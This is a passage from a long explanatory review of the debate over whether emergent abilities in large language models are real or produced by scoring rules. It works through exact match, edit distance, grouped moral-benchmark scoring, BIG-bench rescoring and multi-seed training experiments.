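| 0.2 | 0.03% | 97% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 78% | 24 |
| 0.4 | 1.0% | 36% | 102 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 4% | 313 |

On the 100-question test, the first two models would most likely both score zero, although the second is nearly eight times as likely to answer correctly. Both do better than chance: if each token is one digit, random guessing would get all five right once in 100,000 tries, and the weaker model does so about 32 times as often. Edit distance gives more information from the same 100 answers because it counts errors in all 500 tokens. The two models would average about 4.0 and 3.5 wrong tokens per answer, each with a standard error of about 0.1, so a researcher could easily tell them apart.

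The same difficulty affects multiple-choice tests near the chance level. Separating a true score of 27% from a chance level of 25% by two standard errors takes roughly 1,900 questions, and BIG-bench's logical arguments task has 32.

Schaeffer and colleagues name a third cause, too few large models, which also makes many of the BIG-bench jumps uncertain. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper on what language models lack, illustrates this with a few widely spaced points on a curve such as xⁿ. In March 2023, OpenAI's public interface offered four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The last step is a 26-fold increase. Under the power law above, an increase of that size starting from p = 0.5 raises p to 0.87 and exact match from 3% to 51%, with no model in between to show the gradual rise.

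### Moral tests that score in groups

Any test, whether or not it involves arithmetic, becomes harder to pass if it gives credit only when several answers are all correct, and some moral tests do this. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a five-part benchmark of everyday moral judgments built from more than 130,000 short situations. Two of the parts, commonsense morality and utilitarianism, score each judgment on its own. In the other three, a model gets credit only if it judges every item in a group of related items correctly.

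One kind of question in the justice part describes how someone usually treats another person, then gives four reasons for acting differently this time, two reasonable and two unreasonable. A person who normally lends her brother her car might refuse because he has lost his license, or because he has a new haircut. The model judges each reason separately. In the deontology part, which covers duties, the model judges whether an excuse for refusing a request is reasonable, or whether a responsibility belongs to a given role. The random baseline there is 6.3%, or 0.5 to the fourth power, which implies that these questions also come in groups of four. In the virtue part, the model decides whether each of five character traits fits a situation.

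If a model judges each item correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, grouped scoring gives the same kind of curve as exact match. The last column shows an invented test with groups of twenty.

| p per item | Group of four | Group of five | Group of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.70 | 24% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 66% | 59% | 12% |
| 0.97 | 89% | 86% | 54% |

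So a test designer can make moral judgment look as abrupt as long addition without changing the questions, by grouping them and giving credit only when every answer in a group is right. Groups of four are too small to keep scores near zero for long, though, because a guesser already gets half of the yes-or-no items right. Raising accuracy per item from 50% to 60% roughly doubles the group score, from 6% to 13%. In arithmetic, a guesser gets only about one digit in ten right, so small models start with much lower accuracy per digit.

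The tests are also large enough to detect these early gains. The standard test set has 676 groups for justice, 899 for deontology and 995 for virtue. With 676 groups, the standard error at the chance level is about one percentage point. A model that judged 55% of items correctly would score 9% on groups, which is probably enough to distinguish it from guessing.

Scoring in groups is useful because it tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote many of the related items to differ by only a few words, so that a model couldn't succeed by reacting to superficial features of the text. A model that gives the same verdict on all four justice items would have a per-item accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. Its group score would be zero, which shows that it never separates good reasons from bad ones. A scoring rule can be a good measure of whether anyone should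 rely on a model even if it is a poor guide to how gradually the model improves.

### Unequal tokens and shared errors

The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of being right and that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are false but defend the result as an approximation that resembles the published curves. Their preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but the published version calls it "possibly responsible for some" of them.

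The effect is weaker when errors tend to occur in the same answers. If a model gets 90% of tokens right and its errors are independent, it gets 59% of five-token answers completely right. That share rises to 90% if every answer is either perfect or entirely wrong, and falls to 50% if no answer contains more than one error. Per-token accuracy alone doesn't determine where in that range a model falls.

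When a model samples its answer one token at a time, the chance of the whole answer is exactly the product of the chances of each token, given the correct tokens before it. So for a single question, multiplying is right. The approximation lies in using one value of p for every token and every question, and the two kinds of variation have opposite effects:

- **Between questions:** Suppose that half the questions are so easy that p = 1 and the other half have p = 0.8. The average is still 0.9, but exact match is 66%, not 59%.
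- **Between tokens:** Suppose that four tokens have p = 0.99 and the fifth has p = 0.54. The average is again 0.9, but exact match is 52%.

Edit distance can also mislead when accuracy varies between tokens. If a model always gets four digits of a five-digit answer right and its chance of getting the fifth right rises from 0.1 to 1, exact match rises from 10% to 100%. The share of correct digits rises only from 82% to 100%. The supposedly more faithful metric would then make a real and sudden change in one step of the task look like modest progress.

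In addition problems, carrying is harder than adding two digits. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) examined small models adding 20-digit numbers. Almost all their failures were on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row, and their wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly the leading ones. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small model that multiplied four-digit numbers. The errors that remained after training clustered at two positions and were almost always off by one, as a wrong carry would produce.

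Large commercial models make related mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google (2026) gave seven models and model setups 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Two types of error were common. In a close carry error, the model carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number by a few places before adding. These two types account for 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those by GPT-5 and 92% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025.

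Bie and colleagues tested whether close carry errors are independent. They took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many each model got through before its first error. If errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, these counts would follow a particular distribution. The models often came close to it, especially Google's Gemma 3 27B, though several were less likely to fail at the last close carry. So a formula like pᴸ still roughly applies, but L should be the number of close carries, which occur in about one column in five. A five-digit sum has only about one, so there is little compounding. These results don't establish how GPT-3 failed at short sums in 2020, since a weaker model may have been prone to mistakes in every column.

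Misalignment errors violate the independence assumption, because one slip makes most of the digits wrong. They also depend on how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 receives long numbers in blocks of three digits, with any one or two leftover digits in a shorter token, and it was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three. A formula with a single p can't reproduce that pattern.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests the exponent more directly. The researchers gave leading models of 2025, without calculators or other tools, three tasks that repeat one operation many times: replacing each letter with the next one, adding whole numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. They usually set 100 problems at each length. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, accuracy would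 fall exponentially with length, as pᴸ does. The researchers rejected that pattern on all 19 curves they fitted. Accuracy stayed high for short problems and then fell faster than exponentially.

The researchers describe the accelerating decline in accuracy with an error rate per step that grows with the length of the problem. Suppose the rate starts at 1% and grows by 5% with each added step, which is within the range they estimated. At 40 steps, a constant error rate would leave 67% of answers correct, while the growing rate would leave 7%. Other formulas fitted the data about as well, so the evidence for an accelerating decline is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of it. Solving each quantum problem in two halves raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half the answers right from about 80 to 136.

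These results may not conflict with the independent carry errors that Bie and colleagues found, because Bie and colleagues compared sums with the same number of close carries, most of them about 75 digits long. An error rate that rises with length could look constant within such a set. Misalignment errors, which Bie and colleagues left out of their test, may also explain part of the accelerating decline in addition. The finding by Hou and colleagues mostly supports the mirage argument. If longer answers have a higher error rate per token as well as more tokens, exact match hides even more of a small model's ability than pᴸ suggests. But the study varied problem length, not model size, so it can't show how p changes with scale.

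Errors on moral items in a group probably depart from independence in the opposite direction. The four reasons in a justice group concern the same situation, so a model that interprets the situation correctly will tend to judge all of them correctly. Suppose a model either gets all four items in a group right this way or guesses on each one. At 70% accuracy per item, it would get 40% of the groups right without guessing and score 44% on groups, compared with 24% if its errors were independent. At 90% per item, it would score 81%, compared with 66%. Between these points the group score rises in a straight line with per-item accuracy, so grouping would make the curve steeper but not bend it upward.

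The virtue part shows a different departure, because p varies within each group of five traits even when the model is only guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues give its random baseline as 8.2%, although five coin flips would all come out right only 3.1% of the time. The higher figure matches a guesser who says "fits" at random one time in five, since one trait in each group fits. This guesser is right 20% of the time on the trait that fits and 80% of the time on each of the others. A model that always answered no would get 80% of the items right but score zero, because it would miss the trait that fits in every group.

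Whether grouping makes a moral curve look abrupt depends on how a model's errors cluster, which can't be determined from the group score alone. Publishing per-item accuracy as well would help. If a model got 70% of justice items right, a group score near 24% would fit independent errors, while a score near 44% would suggest that it understands some situations as a whole and guesses on the rest.

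## Rescoring the same answers: what disappears and what remains

The formula in the previous section shows that a scoring rule can make steady progress look like a jump, but not that this explains any published jump. Researchers can check by rescoring the same answers from a family of models under a different rule. If the jump disappears, the first rule helped to create it. If it survives several reasonable rules, the models probably did improve quickly around that size. Most of these tests use arithmetic or short language puzzles, and few include social or moral questions.

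### Sums scored digit by digit

Schaeffer and colleagues started with arithmetic because the best-known claims of emergence concern GPT-3's arithmetic. They used the GPT-3 family that OpenAI offered in 2023, including InstructGPT, which had extra training to follow instructions. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stays near zero for the smaller models and then jumps. The researchers then rescored the same answers by their token edit distance from the correct ones. By this measure, performance improves with each increase in model size, and the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as the formula predicts.

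With more test problems, every model in the family beat chance even under exact match, including the small models that had appeared to score zero. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit.

Edit distance improved across the three smaller models while their exact-match scores barely moved, which is good evidence that they were improving with scale. The evidence that improvement was steady is weaker, because the family had only four models and the 26-fold gap in size between the two largest could hide a sudden improvement.

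It is also unclear what the models were getting better at. The sum of 4,512 and 3,284 is 7,796. A model that writes four random digits will get 3.6 of them wrong on average. A model that has learned only to add the leading digits will write a 7 followed by three random digits, and will get 2.7 wrong on average. Its edit distance is a quarter lower, but it still can't add four-digit numbers and has learned nothing about carrying. A model's partial-credit score can therefore improve because it has learned an easy part of a task, even if it still can't do the hard part.

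### LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks and the 92% figure

For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues used the outputs of Google's LaMDA, which are available through BIG-bench. They found the tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumps, and when they plotted its Brier score on those tasks, the jumps disappeared. LaMDA comes in many more sizes than the GPT-3 family they tested, so its curves show more clearly how steady the improvement is.

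They couldn't rescore the other model families, because the companies had not released the models or their outputs, so they checked which metrics the published jumps depend on. They used a formula from the creators of BIG-bench, which divides the total change in a score by the typical change between neighboring model sizes (the square root of the median squared step). A steady rise, with scores of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60, gives 60/15 = 4. A late jump, with scores of 0, 0, 1, 2 and 60, gives 60/1 = 60. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, at most five had any curves classed as emergent under this formula. In Wei's published, hand-sorted list, emergent tasks appeared under only four metrics, and multiple-choice grade and exact match accounted for more than 92% of them.

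Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) reported the finding in stronger terms. Its article describes "continuous, linear growth" under 25 of 29 metrics. The paper shows only that those 25 metrics had no emergent curves. A curve can also lack a jump because it stays at chance, as on the 45 BIG-bench tasks where every model was guessing.

The 92% figure would mean more if we knew what share of all BIG-bench results use the same two metrics, but the paper doesn't report it. If the two metrics accounted for half of all results, a result under one of them would be about 11 times as likely to be emergent as a result under another metric. If they accounted for 80%, it would be about three times as likely, and if they accounted for 92%, the metric would make no difference. We can't estimate that share from the number of metrics, because many of the 39 look as if they were designed for one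 task or a few, such as a score for gender stereotypes or a count of targets reached.

Comparing tasks that share a metric is more useful. In the Gopher study, accuracy rose steadily on intent recognition but jumped on phrase relatedness, though both were scored with the same multiple-choice rule. That rule may be necessary for many of the jumps, but it can't be sufficient to produce them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some jumps are luck. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so searching every combination would cover up to 88,000 curves (the paper gives the total as about a million). A few would jump by chance, especially on tests with only a few dozen questions. Chance could explain a jump on a test as small as logical arguments, but it is a poor explanation for the jump in three-digit arithmetic, which appears in both GPT-3 and LaMDA.

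Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt improvement. As they trained larger networks to compress and rebuild small pictures, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff stayed flat and then rose sharply. In networks trained to recognize handwritten characters, accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but it jumped when a network got credit only for classifying every character in a sequence correctly, which resembles the way ETHICS scores its justice groups. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce an emergent curve without any sudden change in the network. They don't show how many jumps in language models have that cause, because the researchers picked the rules to produce the effect.

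### The loss improves early but bends

Wei and colleagues had already tried rescoring in 2022, plotting cross-entropy loss beside the original score for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jump. Three of the tasks require a written answer: modified arithmetic, transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), and unscrambling words. The other three, which include logical arguments, are multiple-choice. On all six tasks the loss fell with scale, even among models of up to 27 billion parameters whose scores were close to random, which suggests that the small models were improving before their scores jumped.

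This supports the mirage argument, but the loss curves do not fully fit it. On the three written tasks, the loss has what Wei and colleagues call an "elbow", a bend at the model size where the original score begins to improve. The power law in the mirage calculation has no such bend, because every doubling in size divides the loss by the same factor. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei describes the loss on modified arithmetic as slightly smoother than the exact-match score, but says the loss on IPA transliteration has a large kink that would be hard to predict from the smaller models.

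An elbow suggests that something about the models changed quickly, and changing the scoring rule can't remove the elbow. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a rival proposal that the loss follows a power law with one or more breaks, and accept that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to do so.

The change may partly reflect longer training rather than model size, though. Wei and colleagues report that the LaMDA models with 1.1 billion to 29 billion parameters were trained on 132 to 142 billion tokens each, the next model, with about 68 billion parameters, on 292 billion, and the largest on 674 billion. LaMDA's scores on modified arithmetic began to rise sharply between the 29-billion and 68-billion models, the same step at which the amount of training text roughly doubled. Training computation rose about fivefold at that step, while the number of parameters rose only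 2.4-fold. These six curves aren't enough to separate the effect of longer training from that of size.

The multiple-choice tasks raise a different problem, because a model's loss can improve without the model learning anything about the answers. If two models guess at random on a test with two options, the one that gives its guesses a probability of 0.60 has a lower expected loss than the one that gives them 0.99.

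| Model | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses with 0.99 confidence | 50% | 2.31 | 0.98 |
| Guesses with 0.60 confidence | 50% | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The second model looks far better by cross-entropy and the Brier score, but it has learned only to be less sure of itself.

Something similar seems to have happened with LaMDA. Wei and colleagues found that on the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one, which they attribute to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. The average losses for right and wrong options separated only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose substantially when they did. So at least part of the hidden progress on these tasks was a reduction in overconfidence, while the ability to tell right options from wrong ones appeared at about the scale where accuracy rose. The same caution applies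 to LaMDA's Brier scores in the mirage paper, because a smooth Brier curve could combine an early fall in overconfidence with a later and faster gain in knowledge.

Some critics argue that the jumps come from the logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis, which rescoring does not change. Wei replotted GPT-3's arithmetic results on an ordinary scale, and the rise between about 7 billion and 13 billion parameters was still there, though harder to read. Wei and colleagues also replaced size with perplexity, a measure derived from the loss that reflects how well a model predicts ordinary text, and the MMLU curves for Gopher and Chinchilla kept much the same shape. But perplexity fell almost in step with training computation in these two families, so this change was unlikely to reveal much, and the wide gap before the largest model in each family remains.

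### Partial credit that still jumps

Wei and colleagues also rescored three written-answer tasks with every metric that BIG-bench provides for them, several of which give partial credit. BLEU, a machine-translation metric, counts the short runs of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. BLEURT is a trained model that rates how similar two texts are. Scores jumped under all the metrics, and the researchers concluded that exact-match scoring does not fully explain emergence. They left out word unscrambling and a task on copying words according to instructions, because partial credit for whole words makes little sense there.

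Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BLEU and ROUGE are also sharp metrics. BLEU measures precision separately for runs of one, two, three and four words, then multiplies the results and takes a root, so the whole score is zero if any of the four is zero. A three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly can score zero because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 0.05 to 0.1. They call this a slight increase, though it doubles the number of errors.

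We can extend the earlier formula to estimate how sharply BLEU rises as per-token accuracy improves. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the rest, a run of n tokens is right with probability pⁿ. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the scores for runs of one to four tokens, and the geometric mean of p, p², p³ and p⁴ is p^2.5. For long answers, BLEU therefore behaves roughly like an exact match on two or three tokens.

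| p | Share of tokens right | BLEU, roughly | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 5% | 0.2% | below 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 18% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 41% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 77% | 59% | 12% |

By this estimate both sides are partly right. BLEU does hide early progress, since a model that gets 30% of tokens right scores only 5%. But on a long answer it penalizes errors much less than exact match does, so its score should begin to rise at a smaller model size. Wei reports that on these tasks the partial-credit scores rise sharply at the same threshold as the original ones. If compounding token errors were the whole explanation, the partial-credit scores should have started rising at smaller sizes, at least on tasks with long answers and enough models of different sizes to show the difference. Schaeffer and colleagues' appendix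 on individual metrics also leaves out BLEURT, so their reply doesn't cover every score that jumped.

### Which score is the right one

Wei's main reply to the mirage argument is that exact match measures what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks that giving it partial credit is unhelpful and that any rule for doing so is arbitrary. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior researcher on the mirage paper, took the opposite view when he spoke to Quanta Magazine. In the magazine's example, 376 is surely a better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34.

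Edit distance does not measure numerical closeness. If the correct sum is 378, the answers 376 and 978 each have one wrong digit, although 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600. If the correct answer is 300, then 299 is off by only 1 but has every digit wrong. These examples weaken the case for edit distance as the natural way to give partial credit. It is a good way to find out whether small models have learned anything about the digits, but a poor way to judge how useful their answers are.

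Readers of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues had a similar dispute on the forum LessWrong. One commenter argued that test designers chose accuracy before anyone knew how models would scale, while the critics picked edit distance afterward to make a known jump go away. The commenter also asked what the new metrics had helped predict since then. Another replied that partial credit is obvious, and that teachers rarely grade students on probabilities only because they can't see them. To test whether the metrics were chosen to fit the data, this commenter predicted that progress on most future benchmarks would look continuous under both edit distance and the Brier score if researchers kept using them. That would be a stronger test than rescoring old results, because nobody could adjust the metric after seeing the curve.

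Some real tasks require getting everything right. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* compares the dispute to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the athlete can jump about that high. Jump height is the better measure of training progress, but clearing the hurdle still matters in a race. The post suggests that reasoning tasks are often like this, because one wrong step can ruin a long chain. People may also not know how to divide a complex task into simpler parts until someone has solved it, in which case they can't measure gradual progress.

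Stanford slides on the subject (2026) question whether many of the capabilities that people care about are smooth functions of the probability of each token. They also note that sudden transitions are common in mathematics. In a random network, for example, groups whose members are all linked to one another appear abruptly as the chance of a link between any two points grows. This change is real even though the chance of a link grows smoothly.

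Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that a person may have good reasons to prefer a strict metric. They write that their paper doesn't rule out emergent abilities in language models, and that the best metric may depend on human preferences. They know of no studies on whether people's judgments of quality have thresholds. For predicting how a model will scale, they recommend a continuous metric or, if a strict one is necessary, a test large enough to measure low scores. Much of the argument has been over the preprint's stronger wording.

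The two sides also use "emergent" for different properties. An ability can meet Wei and colleagues' basic definition even if its loss falls smoothly. Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that disputes over metrics miss the point, because an ability is emergent if it arises from the interaction of many simple units and can't be derived from the behavior of any one of them. This standard, like the looser use of the word, doesn't help compare addition with moral judgment.

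### From a smooth loss to a forecast

A smooth metric would settle much of the practical dispute if researchers could use it to predict when a strict one will begin to rise. Wei says he has seen no substantial evidence of this for exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. His team could not use the improving loss on LaMDA's six tasks to predict where the jumps would come. Similarly, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

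Under the power law, such a forecast depends heavily on the exponent a. Suppose the largest model tested has a loss of 0.69 per token on five-token answers, which gives it an exact-match score of 3%. To reach 50%, a model needs a loss of 0.14 per token, a fivefold reduction. That requires a model 15 times as large if a is 0.6, 25 times as large if a is 0.5, and 56 times as large if a is 0.4. A few small models with noisy scores would not usually pin down the exponent that closely, and any elbow beyond the largest tested model would make the forecast worse. A smooth curve can therefore show that success is probably coming but leave the model size needed uncertain by a factor of several.

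Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is even harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), led by the same researcher as the mirage paper, examines why. The team used twelve benchmarks and five families of openly available models with up to 13 billion parameters, including many versions saved partway through training. For every question, they calculated the correlation between a model's score and the amount of computation used to train it. A correlation of 1 means that more computation always brings a better score.

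They then repeated this at each step from a model's raw output to its grade. The raw output is the log-probability of the right answer among everything the model could write. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The last step converts those probabilities into a Brier score or marks the answer right or wrong. The table shows the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

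| Score for each question | Share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer among all possible text | about 90% |
| Probability of the right answer among the listed options | about 40% |
| Brier score | little or no change from the row above |
| Accuracy | lower still |

Most of the loss of predictability comes from the wrong options, before anyone applies a threshold. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.40. If it splits the remainder evenly, each wrong option gets 0.20 and the model is correct. If it gives the whole remainder to one wrong option, that option gets 0.60 and the model is wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires predicting how the probability of every wrong option will change. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as computation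 increases, but that for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by many orders of magnitude. They also argue that these variations don't cancel out when researchers average over a whole test.

A 2024 study qualifies the mirage paper's result on LaMDA. The mirage paper replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which made whole-task curves smooth, and described the improvement as predictable. The 2024 study concluded that the Brier score is not enough to restore predictability, so simply switching to a continuous metric does not solve the problem. Both findings can hold because an average over many questions may rise smoothly while scores on individual questions change erratically.

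The study's last step probably overstates how much scoring by accuracy reduces predictability. Accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1, which limits its correlation with computation even when progress across models is perfectly orderly. If eight models of increasing size attempt a question and only the largest gets it right, the rank correlation is 0.58, below the 0.75 line. The study also measures how closely scores follow computation in existing models, which is easier than predicting the scores of larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every option of every question, but say it is unclear whether such trends would extrapolate accurately. They cite another group's finding that results become more predictable when researchers combine dozens of benchmarks. That would help a company planning a large training run, but not someone asking about a single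 ability.

### Where social and moral tasks come in

The GPT-3 experiment, the clearest case of a jump disappearing, involved only arithmetic. The written tasks that Wei and colleagues rescored involved arithmetic, phonetic spelling and scrambled words. One of their multiple-choice tasks, logical arguments, has "social reasoning" among its BIG-bench keywords, but it tests whether a model can follow an argument. The 92% count covers tasks such as Social IQa and causal judgment, since both are on Wei's list, but it is only a tally of the metrics used for emergent tasks and involved no rescoring.

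The 2024 study covered both domains. Its twelve benchmarks include Social IQa and the mathematics word problems of MathQA, and it treats each of the 57 MMLU subjects separately, including Moral Disputes, Moral Scenarios and Abstract Algebra. Schaeffer and colleagues report similar patterns across all the benchmarks. Their results give no reason to think that accuracy on multiple-choice questions follows scale more closely for social questions than for mathematical ones.

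Wrong options also make it harder to compare a multiple-choice social test with written arithmetic. In an invented question, Sam learns that a friend has broken his laptop, and the model must say how Sam will feel. The correct answer is "annoyed". Suppose the model gives "annoyed" a probability of 0.30, "worried" 0.35 and "proud" 0.05. If the options are "annoyed", "proud" and "hungry", the model gets the question right. If the designer replaces "hungry" with "worried", the same model gets it wrong. The size at which a family of models starts to pass therefore depends on how plausible the designer made the wrong answers. This doesn't affect written arithmetic, where the model writes out its answer instead of choosing from a list.

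## Training experiments on sudden learning

Most published model families contain one finished model per size, so a jump in performance between two sizes could come from the difference in size or from chance in a single training run. Rescoring the answers can't separate the two, so researchers train many models that differ only by chance. They can also see when an ability appears by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. They have run such experiments on addition, counting, word problems and exam questions. For moral judgment, the closest studies date from 2026 and examine a model's internal activity, not its answers.

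### Two hundred runs at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models from scratch to add. They trained 200 models at each size, varying only the random seed, a number that sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. In one series, every model had six layers and between one and twelve attention heads (units that let a model use earlier tokens) per layer. In the other, every model had eight heads per layer and between one and twelve layers.

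The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers, so success required a procedure that works beyond the lengths in training. To help them, the models wrote each answer from the last digit to the first, the order in which people carry, and received labels marking each digit's position. Each exact-match score came from 64,000 test sums, so a score near zero was not due to a small test.

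At the smallest sizes, every model failed on the longer numbers. At many of the larger sizes, the 200 scores fell into two clusters, one low and one high. The most common score jumped when the high cluster became the larger one, while the average score rose more gradually. Zhao and colleagues also counted any run above 20% as a success. The share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually, except for a sharper change between two and three layers.

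Exact match on such long answers could produce a pile of scores near zero by itself. Suppose that the runs differed only in their accuracy on each digit, spread evenly from 0.90 to 0.995. Their exact-match scores on 40-digit answers would range from about 1% to 82%, and every run below 0.95 would score under 13%. The team therefore also used a continuous metric. For each sum, they found the token of the correct answer on which the model had the highest loss, and they averaged that figure over all the test sums:

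error = average over sums of (largest loss on any token in the answer)

The largest loss on any token reveals a single difficult carry that an average over dozens of easy digits would hide. This score also has no threshold and doesn't multiply probabilities together. If the loss on every token changes smoothly, the largest one changes without a jump. The runs still formed two clusters under this score, and under the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct token. This is stronger evidence against a pure scoring effect than most rescoring of published answers, because the models in both clusters were the same size and had the same kind of training data. They differed in whether they had found a procedure for longer sums.

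Successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series of models and at two heads per layer in the other. Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity for the task. It is smaller than the size at which most runs succeed, so a researcher who trains one model at each size will usually overestimate how large a model has to be. On a second task, counting from one number to another, single-layer models were below the minimum. They counted almost perfectly over the lengths they were trained on, but all of them failed on sequences twice as long, at every width the team tried.

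### Drawing a curve through one model per size

In a hypothetical family of models in five sizes, a successful training run scores 80% and a failed run scores 0%. The chance of success rises evenly with size.

| Size | Chance that a run succeeds | Average score over many runs | One possible set of single runs | Another possible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% | 80% |
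| 3 | 50% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 70% | 56% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 80% | 80% |

The average rises in a straight line, but a researcher who trains only one model at each size won't see this. About 57% of the time, the five runs will show a single jump from 0 to 80%, which could fall between any two neighboring sizes. About 41% of the time, the curve will drop at least once. Training five models at each size would still leave a standard error of up to 22 points on the share of runs that succeed. Two hundred models at each size would reduce it to 3.5 points or less.

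Zhao and colleagues found both abrupt and gradual curves in their own data. On the counting task, they trained models with 250 random seeds at each size and drew one curve per seed across the sizes. The most abrupt of the 250 curves looked emergent and the most even was close to a straight line, although the training data and settings were the same. However, each curve connects results from unrelated models, because the same seed produces different starting parameters at each size.

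Luck can also make larger models look worse. On the counting task, the average score fell and then rose as the team widened the models. Among the runs that scored above 50%, the average kept improving with width, so the dip occurred because a smaller share of runs succeeded. A similar effect may explain why larger models did worse on some published tasks, but checking would require training very large models many times.

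It is uncertain how much of this applies to the well-known jumps in arithmetic. LaMDA's scores on modified arithmetic stayed near zero in all eleven models up to 29 billion parameters. If each model had a one-in-four chance of success, all eleven would fail only about 4% of the time. So the chance of success was probably low across that whole range, and luck more likely moved the threshold by a model size or two than created it. The addition experiment also tested sums longer than any in training, and runs tend to differ most on such inputs. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which random seeds made little difference to performance on data similar to the training data.

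### Clusters in exam questions and grammar

Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues partly reset existing ones. They took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. Each new set of random values substituted for training from scratch with a new seed.

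When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most of the 80 smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, one group scored near zero and another scored 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models reached that level at 10%. The smaller models' cross-entropy on the MMLU questions also formed clusters at that percentage, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster. Their loss on the general training text had a smooth distribution with one peak.

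A score near zero on a four-option test is far below the 25% expected from guessing, and means the model isn't answering in the required format. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer with one of the options, which is a different skill from knowing history or applied ethics. Learning this skill can't fully explain the published MMLU jumps, because the small Gopher and Chinchilla models scored close to 25% and so were already choosing among the options.

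A third experiment shows that results can vary more between training runs for larger models than for smaller ones. The team trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and an incorrect rule that moves the first one. They then tested sentences in which the rules give different answers. Models with three layers clustered around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it every time. A single run at each size could therefore show a large jump or a collapse, depending on the seed.

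### Thresholds in the loss

Size alone is an incomplete measure of a model's progress, because the amount of training text also affects what it learns. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* plots test scores against pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting ordinary text during the main phase of training. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, which gives about 60 to 70 points per model. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens.

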